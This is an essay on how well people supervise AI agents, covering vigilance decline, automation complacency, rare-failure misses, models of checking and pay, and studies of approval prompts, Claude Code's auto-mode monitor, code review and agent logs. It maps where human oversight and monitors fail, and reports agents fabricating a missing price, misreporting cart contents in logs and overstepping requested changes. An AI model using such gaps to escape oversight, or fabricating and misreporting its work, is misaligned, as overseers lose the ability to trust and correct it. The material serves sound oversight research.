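Most jobs differ from the laboratory task of watching a pointer. Casner and Schooler, in *Vigilance impossible* (2015), point out that people who monitor for a living often get breaks from the task, which may limit the decline. Others attribute the decline to laboratory displays, which bore people and give them no control. In another drone simulation, the decline disappeared when participants could use the mouse to destroy the targets they spotted. Experienced operators may also compensate by using what they know about a system to decide when to look closely. Sharpe and colleagues accept that such factors change the size of the decline in real jobs.

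They nevertheless think that workplaces have the same problem. They cite a review of occupational studies in the military, healthcare, nuclear power, air traffic control and lifeguarding, which found that performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. In some studies, lifeguards' performance began to decline after 5 minutes of watching continuously. Those with more experience or better working memory were affected differently, but their performance still declined.

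The effect sizes in that review often exceeded 0.70 on a scale called partial eta squared. This measure leaves out variation that the analysis attributes to other causes, which usually includes lasting differences between people when researchers test the same people repeatedly. The values therefore don't quite support Sharpe and colleagues' interpretation that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. The decline may be very regular but modest in size.

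Some of the other evidence concerns problems other than the length of a watch. Radiologists became slower and less accurate after overnight shifts, and sailors who slept badly had more lapses, but lost sleep alone could explain both findings. Workers in jobs that require high vigilance had accidents twice as severe as those in other jobs, perhaps because their jobs are more dangerous. The lifeguard studies are the most relevant, since lifeguards, like people overseeing an AI system, watch continuously for rare events that they must not miss.

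The laboratory result probably applies best to a supervisor whose only job is to watch. During the Bun rewrite, Sumner looked for problems, changed the agents' instructions and followed the effects, so his work was closer to the drone simulation with the mouse. Someone hired to watch sixteen quiet agent windows has a job much more like that of Mackworth's subjects.

### What restores detection

Rest has the clearest effect, and fairly short interruptions can work. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people watched a clock and responded to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected less and reacted more slowly over time. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. Noyes reports that Mackworth improved performance with measures including shorter working periods, breaks and feedback.

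Rotation uses the same principle while keeping someone on watch. Suppose a person detects 85% of failures in the first half hour and 75% in each half hour after that. Working alone for two hours, this person detects 77.5% on average. If two such people alternate every half hour and recover fully in between, they average 85%. Misses fall by a third, from 22.5% to 15%. Breaks can't remove the remaining 15%, because even a rested person misses those failures. The calculation ignores handovers. Someone who takes over a long agent run has to learn what the agent has been doing, and may miss a failure that began before the change. Sharpe and colleagues note that there are no agreed, evidence-based standards for how long a person should monitor continuously, and call for trials that compare structured rotation with attempts to improve people's attention.

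Training helps people recognise failures. Practice in vigilance tasks can raise hits while lowering false alarms, which means people get better at telling signals from noise and don't just change how readily they report one. Most of the gain seems to come within the first five to ten hours. In some experiments on airport screening, trained people showed no decline. The evidence is less encouraging for lifeguards and for experienced meditators, whose attention eventually falters even though they have trained it directly. Teaching people what failures look like is therefore more worthwhile than teaching them how to concentrate.

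Sharpe and colleagues describe the benefit of motivation as real but modest. Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, help more. They can substantially reduce the decline, but they don't eliminate it.

Feedback reduced or eliminated the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but supervisors of AI agents seldom learn what they missed, because often nobody knows that there was a failure. Seeded failures, which are harmless fakes inserted to measure detection, could provide this feedback. They would have to look like real failures, since in clock experiments extra artificial signals reduced the decline only when they resembled the real ones.

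Designers can also make the signs of failure last longer. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view until someone notices them. Mackworth's skips were gone within a second, but a suspicious command can stay marked at the top of a supervisor's screen. A supervisor who was daydreaming when it appeared can still find it later if the detection window is long enough.

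## Why reliable systems are watched less closely

A supervisor can also miss failures early in a shift, before time on watch has had much effect. In automation complacency, people with other work to do pay less attention to a system that seems to be working. People also tend to overlook what they are looking for when it is very rare. Both effects make a reliable system hard to supervise, but they have different causes and remedies.

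### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested 40 people with a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had described the main experiment, with 24 people, in detail. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand while software monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

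In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a gauge's pointer off centre. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared.

For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed, but also to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks.

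The two groups performed about equally in the first block and differed in every block after that. People whose software varied were soon catching over 80% of the failures, while those with constant software caught far fewer, about a third on average according to later accounts of the experiment. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off without warning, leaving participants to handle all the malfunctions themselves. The constant group improved but still did not match the other group.

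Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and if it keeps behaving the same way, they have no reason to revise that view. Software that is noticeably worse in every other ten-minute period gives them a reason.

The experiment showed that whether a system's reliability is constant affects how well people catch its failures. It did not show that more reliable systems get less attention, though people often cite it as proof of that. Within the constant group, participants whose system was 87.5% reliable did no worse than those whose system was 56.25% reliable, although they had only two failures to find in each block instead of seven. The evidence that the level of reliability matters comes from later work.

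The other experiment in the 1993 paper also limits what one can conclude. Participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. The complacency appeared only when other tasks competed for their attention.

### A single failure

Software that misses one malfunction in eight is much less reliable than the AI agents people now supervise. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a situation closer to today's, in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks together, another only watched the gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

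Fewer people doing all three tasks noticed the single automation failure than noticed a malfunction when they were in charge of the gauges themselves. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People doing the simple vigilance task also did better early on, but people who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late. Each person had only one chance, so the detection rates are the percentages of people who noticed and don't show whether anyone was consistently good at it.

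Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, raised reliability to levels they considered realistic. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability rose, they trusted the automation more and detected fewer failures. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was worse on displays that took more thought to check. The study grew out of Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), which found that people who reported more trust, confidence and frequent use of automation monitored less well overall.

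Trust may not cause the lower detection. Reliability could raise trust and reduce checking separately. People who check less also see fewer failures, which gives them more reason to trust the system. Singh, Tiwari and Singh also found more complacency with highly reliable, constant automation, in a study of 120 people without pilot training who had practised for 30 or 60 minutes.

The finding about experience is the most worrying one for the oversight of long-running agents. A new supervisor is inexperienced at spotting failures but probably still suspicious. After six months of seeing the agent get nearly everything right, the same supervisor is better at recognizing failures but has less reason to check for them.

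### Attention that goes elsewhere

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that complacency is mainly a matter of how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks has to take attention from one to give it to another, and people take it from the automated task because that task can usually run without it. This does no visible harm until the automation fails, which can take a long time, and people grow more confident with each uneventful hour that it is safe to look away.

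This explains why complacency nearly disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task. It also suggests that a supervisor who also handles email and meetings will do worse than one who only monitors the agent, although the supervisor with the single task is more prone to the decline in performance that comes with time on watch.

In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would monitor an automated task better if its gauges were in the centre of the screen, where they were already looking. With only 12 participants, they again found that people detected failures poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and well when it varied. So having the information in view isn't enough, because people can look at a display without taking in what it shows. The same is probably true of a window of agent output in the middle of the monitor.

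Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Training that exposes people to the automation's failures does seem to help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system with the help of software. Those who saw the software give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong, though they still did not check everything they needed to. A company could similarly let new supervisors work with an agent that really fails before giving them the reliable one.

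### Things that are seldom there

Complacent people look less, but people also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even if searching is their only task. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task resembling luggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

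Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12%. The inserted cancers were seeded failures, and the result suggests that a test in which failures are common will overstate how many a person catches in ordinary work.

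In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to the same shift in criterion that occurs in long watches. People could distinguish images with a target from images without one as well as before.

Several remedies failed, including making people slow down. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of the misses were slips, in which people who had got used to answering "no" pressed the key too soon. When people could correct their last answer, they no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets despite being able to correct themselves. An undo button is easy to add and worth having, but it won't help a reviewer who never noticed the problem.

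The remedy that worked in the 2007 experiments was brief retraining. From time to time, people viewed a short run of images with frequent targets and immediate feedback on their answers. They then kept the better criterion during longer periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

The retrained criterion also produces more false alarms. These are worth accepting if a miss means a lost database and a false alarm means a minute's delay. But the new criterion may not last if the people waiting for the agent complain about every stop.

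### How often it makes sense to check

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure doesn't necessarily mean the supervisor was at fault. A person watching several things can't look at all of them at once, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible. It also makes sense to check a part less often if it seldom fails. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher should therefore first work out how often that person ought to have checked, and then show that they checked less often.

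A simple model shows what an optimal rate looks like. Suppose each check costs k dollars and always reveals a failure if there is one. Failures occur with probability p per hour, and each does L dollars of harm for every hour until someone finds it. If the supervisor checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so

cost per hour = k/T + pLT/2

The cost is lowest when

T = √(2k ÷ (pL))

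Suppose a check costs $2 and an unnoticed failure costs $100 an hour. If the system fails once in 100 hours, the supervisor should check every 2 hours. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, the best interval is 20 hours. The average failure then lasts 10 hours instead of 1, which makes the supervisor look negligent by comparison. But because failures are a hundred times rarer, the harm from unnoticed failures drops from $1 to 10 cents per hour of operation.

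The answer changes when harm comes all at once. Suppose a failure does no damage for W hours and then causes an irreversible loss of B dollars. In this model, checking less often than every W hours reduces the cost of checking and the share of failures caught in the same proportion. The supervisor should therefore either check every W hours or not at all. Checking is worthwhile if B is greater than k ÷ (pW), where k is the cost of a check and p is the chance of failure per hour. With a five-hour window and the same $2 check, the loss has to exceed $40 when failures come once in 100 hours, and $4,000 when they come once in 10,000. If the loss exceeds the threshold for a more reliable system, the supervisor should still check that system every five hours.

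The flight simulation had such a window, since each fault lasted ten seconds. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best way to divide attention in that kind of task and found that it doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties under the model than others did. This answers Moray and Inagaki by their own standard, though the result depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking and to missing a fault.

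Another reply comes from the 1993 experiment, in which both groups had on average the same number of failures to find until the software was switched off. The group with varying reliability found far more of them and did just as well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the group with constant reliability could evidently have caught more without any measurable loss elsewhere. But the experimenters recorded what people detected, not where they looked, so they couldn't say how much of the difference came from checking too seldom.

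Moray and Inagaki are right that a low hit rate doesn't prove that a supervisor is careless. But a failure missed for good reasons does as much harm to the people relying on that supervisor as one missed through carelessness. How much checking is optimal also depends on whose interests one counts, because the supervisor does the checking while the company, its customers or the public bear most of the harm.

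### Paying people to stay attentive

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models how people make decisions with AI advice. In the model, a person accepts the advice unless working out the answer alone is worth the effort. Suppose a worker is right 99% of the time when working alone and the AI is right 97% of the time. If avoiding the extra work is worth $1 to the worker and a right answer is worth $20 more than a wrong one, the worker will accept the AI's answer, because a gain of two percentage points is worth only 40 cents.

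*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, applies similar reasoning to oversight. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, so a company may rationally delay using better AI, do without oversight, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

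Here is a simple version. Attention costs the supervisor c dollars of effort per hour. Failures occur with probability p per hour, and attention raises the hit rate by D. If the employer pays a reward R for each catch, being attentive earns the supervisor an extra R × p × D per hour on average. This covers the effort only if

R ≥ c ÷ (pD)

With c = $10 and D = 0.5, the reward must be at least $2,000 at one failure in 100 hours, and $200,000 at one in 10,000. The same formula gives the smallest harm that makes the attention worth paying for. At one failure in 10,000 hours, if a failure costs everyone together less than $200,000, it is cheaper to let the failure happen than to pay for the attention.

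The $200,000 reward doesn't mean an enormous wage bill, because the employer rarely pays it. If an attentive supervisor catches 80% of failures, the expected reward is $16 an hour in both cases. But someone who works 2,000 hours a year would meet a failure only about once in five years, and few people will concentrate every day for a reward that far off. Such a large reward would also give a supervisor a strong incentive to stage a failure if they could. Mistaken beliefs about the AI can also affect how closely people watch it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken ideas of what an AI can do affect their effort. In the example, a supervisor who is offered $2,000 per catch and believes that failures are a hundred times rarer than they are will value an hour of attention at 10 cents.

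The wage bill does rise steeply with reliability if the employer pays for correct results instead of caught failures. If the supervisor gets R for every hour that ends without an unnoticed failure, attention again raises the chance of payment by pD, so R has to be just as large. But the employer now pays it nearly every hour, which comes to about $2,000 an hour with the less reliable system and $200,000 with the better one. Most of this money pays the supervisor for work the AI got right by itself.

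Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove this for a wider class of payments in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the failure rate. Random spot checks and comparisons of several workers' answers don't avoid the problem, because both still reward correct results regardless of who or what produced them. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus that rises steeply for a perfect record, have a much lower minimum payment, which grows with the logarithm of 1/p if the worker doesn't mind risk. When the failure rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second doubles. Actual payments could rise faster than these minimums.

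Yin and colleagues propose paying for seeded failures instead. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer now and then and pays the supervisor a bonus for correcting it. The incentive then depends on how often the employer does this, not on how often the AI fails. In the example above, one seeded failure every ten hours would need a bonus of only $200, whether real failures come every 100 hours or every 10,000. The expected cost is again $16 an hour, but the supervisor now earns something most weeks. Seeded failures also raise the prevalence of failures, which should counteract the effect of rarity. They work only if the supervisor can't recognise them without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

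They tested the scheme on existing survey and protein data, using a formula in place of the workers' actual effort, and reported large savings. This shows that the mathematics works, but not that people would behave as the formula assumes. All these models assume that people can choose to supply attention in return for payment. That is partly true, since motivation modestly improves performance in long watches, but payment can't stop a supervisor's mind from wandering when they don't notice it happening.

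### Whether better AI makes matters worse

A more reliable AI system can be safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its failures, because it fails less often. If a system fails 10 times in 1,000 hours and the supervisor catches 80% of the failures, 2 get through. If a better system fails once in the same period and the supervisor has only a 30% chance of catching the failure, an average of 0.7 get through. That is almost two thirds fewer, even though the supervisor catches an average of 0.3 failures instead of 8.

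The table compares these two cases with three in which better AI does make things worse. The figures are invented, and in the last column an ordinary missed failure counts as 1.

| Situation | Failures | Hit rate | Caught | Missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, 1,000 hours | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Much better system | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Slightly better system | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
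| Much better system, failures five times as grave | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Much better system, used for 5,000 hours | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The third row shows that a modest improvement can be worse than none if it makes the supervisor relax. But a large enough improvement outweighs the lost oversight. A supervisor who catches 80% of failures lets one in five through, so once the system fails less than a fifth as often as before, fewer failures get through even if nobody is watching. For a supervisor who catches 98%, failures would have to become more than fifty times rarer, so a company can lose more by letting better oversight lapse.

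The more serious worry is that the remaining failures may be worse. In the example, total harm rises if they are on average more than about 2.9 times as harmful as the original ones. This could easily happen, because developers fix visible, frequent failures first, which leaves the silent ones. Companies also give a system that has proved reliable more permissions and more important work, so its next mistake affects more. If a company also removes a backup or an approval step because nothing has gone wrong lately, it loses protection that did not depend on the supervisor's attention.

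Using a system more increases the total harm to expect from it, just as greater harm per failure does. A team that replaces one agent with five copies of a better one gets five times the running hours, and the copies may all make the same mistake on the same day.

The flight simulation offers a small real example of a more reliable system doing worse. Software that alternated between the two reliability levels left people an average of 4.5 failures to catch per block, and since they caught over 80%, they missed fewer than one. Software with a constant 87.5% reliability left two, but if people caught about a third of them, they missed about 1.3. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability level, because one system's reliability varied and the other's was constant. When reliability was constant, people missed far fewer failures with the more reliable version.

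That makes it hard to recommend choosing less reliable AI, one of the company responses in the Wharton summary. In the first two rows of the table, going back to the worse system would give the supervisor more to do but would nearly triple the missed failures. Seeded failures give the supervisor something to find without the damage. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative also suggests AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. A supervisor who knew that nine tenths of an agent's failures came from one tenth of its actions could check those actions closely and would encounter failures there nine times as often as in the work as a whole.

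## Approving actions and reviewing finished work

Requiring approval prevents a harmful action from going through just because the supervisor was looking elsewhere, but the supervisor can still click "yes" without reading the request. Similarly, someone reviewing a finished program can spend several minutes on it, run it and question the agent about it without ever examining the line that is wrong. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people miss failures in these two ways.

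### A dangerous command among routine ones

Until August 2026, Claude Code users had to approve each action by default. Anthropic then began replacing this default on its individual and team plans with "auto mode", in which an automated monitor checks actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers.

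The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run whatever the tester answered. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

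The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the monitor allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the monitor alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands the monitor blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Six refusals are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a person can't be relied on to catch what the monitor misses.

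Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify a change to it, so it is an interested party. It had designed auto mode to block irreversible and destructive actions, and most of the test commands were presumably of that kind. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so they were probably less careful than a developer would be with a company's database. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful.

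Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so 13.6% is a share of people, as in the flight simulation with a single failure. The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Approval fatigue, in which people give each request less thought as requests accumulate, is a likely cause of the drop from 17% to 5% but may not explain all of it.

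Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers either. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their sensitivity was about 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the supervisor in the earlier example of 10,000 actions. At that sensitivity, catching half of the dangerous commands would mean refusing about 22% of the harmless ones. This estimate is rough and combines data from two groups of people, but it suggests that telling people to refuse more often would not solve the problem.

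The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the monitor still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Its performance on real traffic is a separate question. The experiment shows that routine approval by people like these testers is weak protection, and this finding doesn't depend on auto mode.

### Plans and permissions

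Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they caught a failure, but with a rejection rate this high, users must be reading at least some of the plans.

A plan probably gets more attention than a permission request because the plan comes once, before the work, and describes what the user is about to get. A permission request comes in the middle of other work and is often a technical command whose effect the user has to figure out. Refusing it also delays a task the user wants finished.

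In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers' most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. The developers were answering from memory, and risky commands may be rarer, but the answers suggest that people mainly watch for an agent that is doing the wrong task.

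Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Even an excellent code review can miss harm that an agent does while working, such as reading a password file or deleting data, because that harm may never appear in the code.

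Knowing about the risk did not make people more careful either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving more without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

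Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed, were an exception. They approved four of the more dangerous kinds of action without close review less often, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. All of this is self-reported. People who inspect diffs may be careful by temperament, but a diff also gives them something definite to check.

Many users no longer approve every action. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that relies on its staff to approve actions should find out how many of them still see the prompts.

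### Approval with few, plain prompts

People review an AI system's actions better when requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them. Every prompt described the action in ordinary language, including the recipient, data or amount of money involved.

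The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each action. They blocked unauthorised actions at more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Here, 39% of the actions were unauthorised, so people saw them often, and with only 18 prompts they had little time to tire.

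Yan also tested a design in which people set a rule beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved each unauthorised action when the system asked them about it.

| Unauthorised action | Asked about every action | Asked because of their own rule |
|---|---|---|
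| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Nearly everyone approved the airport call, probably because they thought it helpful, so it is debatable whether approving it should be scored as missing a failure. If the call is excluded, the people who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 68% of the unauthorised ones.

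The rules were meant to let people settle permissions in advance, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Overall, this design blocked 20 percentage points less than the design that asked people to approve every action. Part of the difference in the table could arise because the results for each category exclude people who set it to "never". That can't explain the spending results, where 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and about 61% of them approved each purchase. If the other four had all refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%. Perhaps people felt that they had already dealt with the risk by writing a rule, but the experiment did not test this.

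In another group, an AI model let 8 harmless actions through and asked people about only the other 10, which included all 7 unauthorised ones. People still blocked only 54% of the unauthorised actions, so fewer prompts and a much higher share of real failures did not improve detection here. Reviewing all 18 actions may not have been tiring enough for a reduction to help, so the result might differ over a working day. It does show that removing routine prompts isn't enough if people can't tell, or don't mind, that an action goes beyond what they asked for.

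### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 show that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. This share rises to over 40% as users gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they reach this level at around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring.

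Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action. Within the company, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

Interruptions may have risen simply because an agent that doesn't stop for approval can run longer in each turn, which gives users more time to interrupt. If users interrupted at a constant rate per minute, turns only 1.8 times as long would raise the share of interrupted turns from 5% to 9%. New users can also stop an action by refusing an approval prompt, without interrupting the agent, so counting only interruptions understates how often they intervene.

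Counting interruptions also misses the objections people raise after the agent has stopped. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions from real users, people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they shared the work. Yet the commits (saved sets of changes) that agents wrote alone introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for commits that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed, and an automatic scanner counted the weaknesses. Still, users can evidently object often and miss flaws that don't stop the program from working.

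Whether experienced users supervise better or just less depends on the action. If people stop only one in seven dangerous commands when asked for approval, as Anthropic's testers did, they lose little protection by turning approval off, and they may well catch more by following the work with interest. But they have to interrupt before the harm becomes irreversible. A deletion without a backup is irreversible immediately, so a user who has turned off approval has no chance to stop it. Nobody has measured what share of dangerous actions the same users catch with and without approval, so there is no direct answer yet.

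### Reviewing code that looks correct

Reviewers can take as long as they want, but they still need to work out what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote a function, such as one that adds up gym members' charges and refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it in, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

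Each participant was given six tasks. The code was correct in two, had a visible defect in two, and had a silent defect in two. Visible defects made the checks fail with an explanation of the problem, but the checks passed when the defect was silent. In the billing task, for example, a function with a silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero.

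Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same for the defects they fixed and those they missed, so a company can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which work needs another look.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers would find more defects if they spent five more minutes looking. When participants succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not using the keyboard, which may mean they were reading or thinking.

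Nearly everyone did some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a check aimed at a specific risk, bringing the total fixed to 28. By far the largest loss is between the first two rows. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to reveal the problem. Participants who had evidence that exposed a defect fixed it about three quarters of the time. The results therefore support telling reviewers which requirements nobody has tested more than they support telling reviewers to check more.

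More skilled programmers fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing the results of their earlier work. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects, perhaps because they now knew that passing code could be wrong.

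A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When the silent defect came in the very next task, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). These samples are very small, so they are weak evidence that a single success makes people relax. The 11 attempts came from only six people, and a few weak programmers or hard tasks could account for much of the difference. Regardless of how many tasks came between, detection was close to 40% both before and after a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

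The 39% is also not a general hit rate for code review, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes. A third of the tasks had a silent defect, far more than most real agents produce, and rarer defects would probably be harder to catch. People who know their own project well might do better than these participants did on short exercises.

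### Long logs and convincing explanations

People can also review the logs that many agents produce of what they did, but an agent that works for hours can write far more than a person can read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Only 20% reported logging or auditing the agent's actions.

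*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each with twelve participants, on how people use such logs with a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. The original log listed every step with text and screenshots, and participants found it long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Of the 31 finished attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result.

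One participant ordering a pizza believed a log entry that listed three items added to the cart, when there were only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The agent could not find the price for young visitors and often made one up. Three of the six participants affected noticed, but none of those three then got the right answer. The log therefore has the same weakness as the agent's completion report. Both are the agent's own account of its work and can be wrong, so a reviewer sometimes has to check the result directly.

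In the second experiment, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether the agent's answer was right. A flowchart showed the steps. A text with citations linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
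|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each percentage for wrong answers is based on only 23 judgments, and each summary had its own set of tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the specification's lead. Participants' written comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible procedure and still read the wrong price, and seeing the procedure clearly may distract people from such errors.

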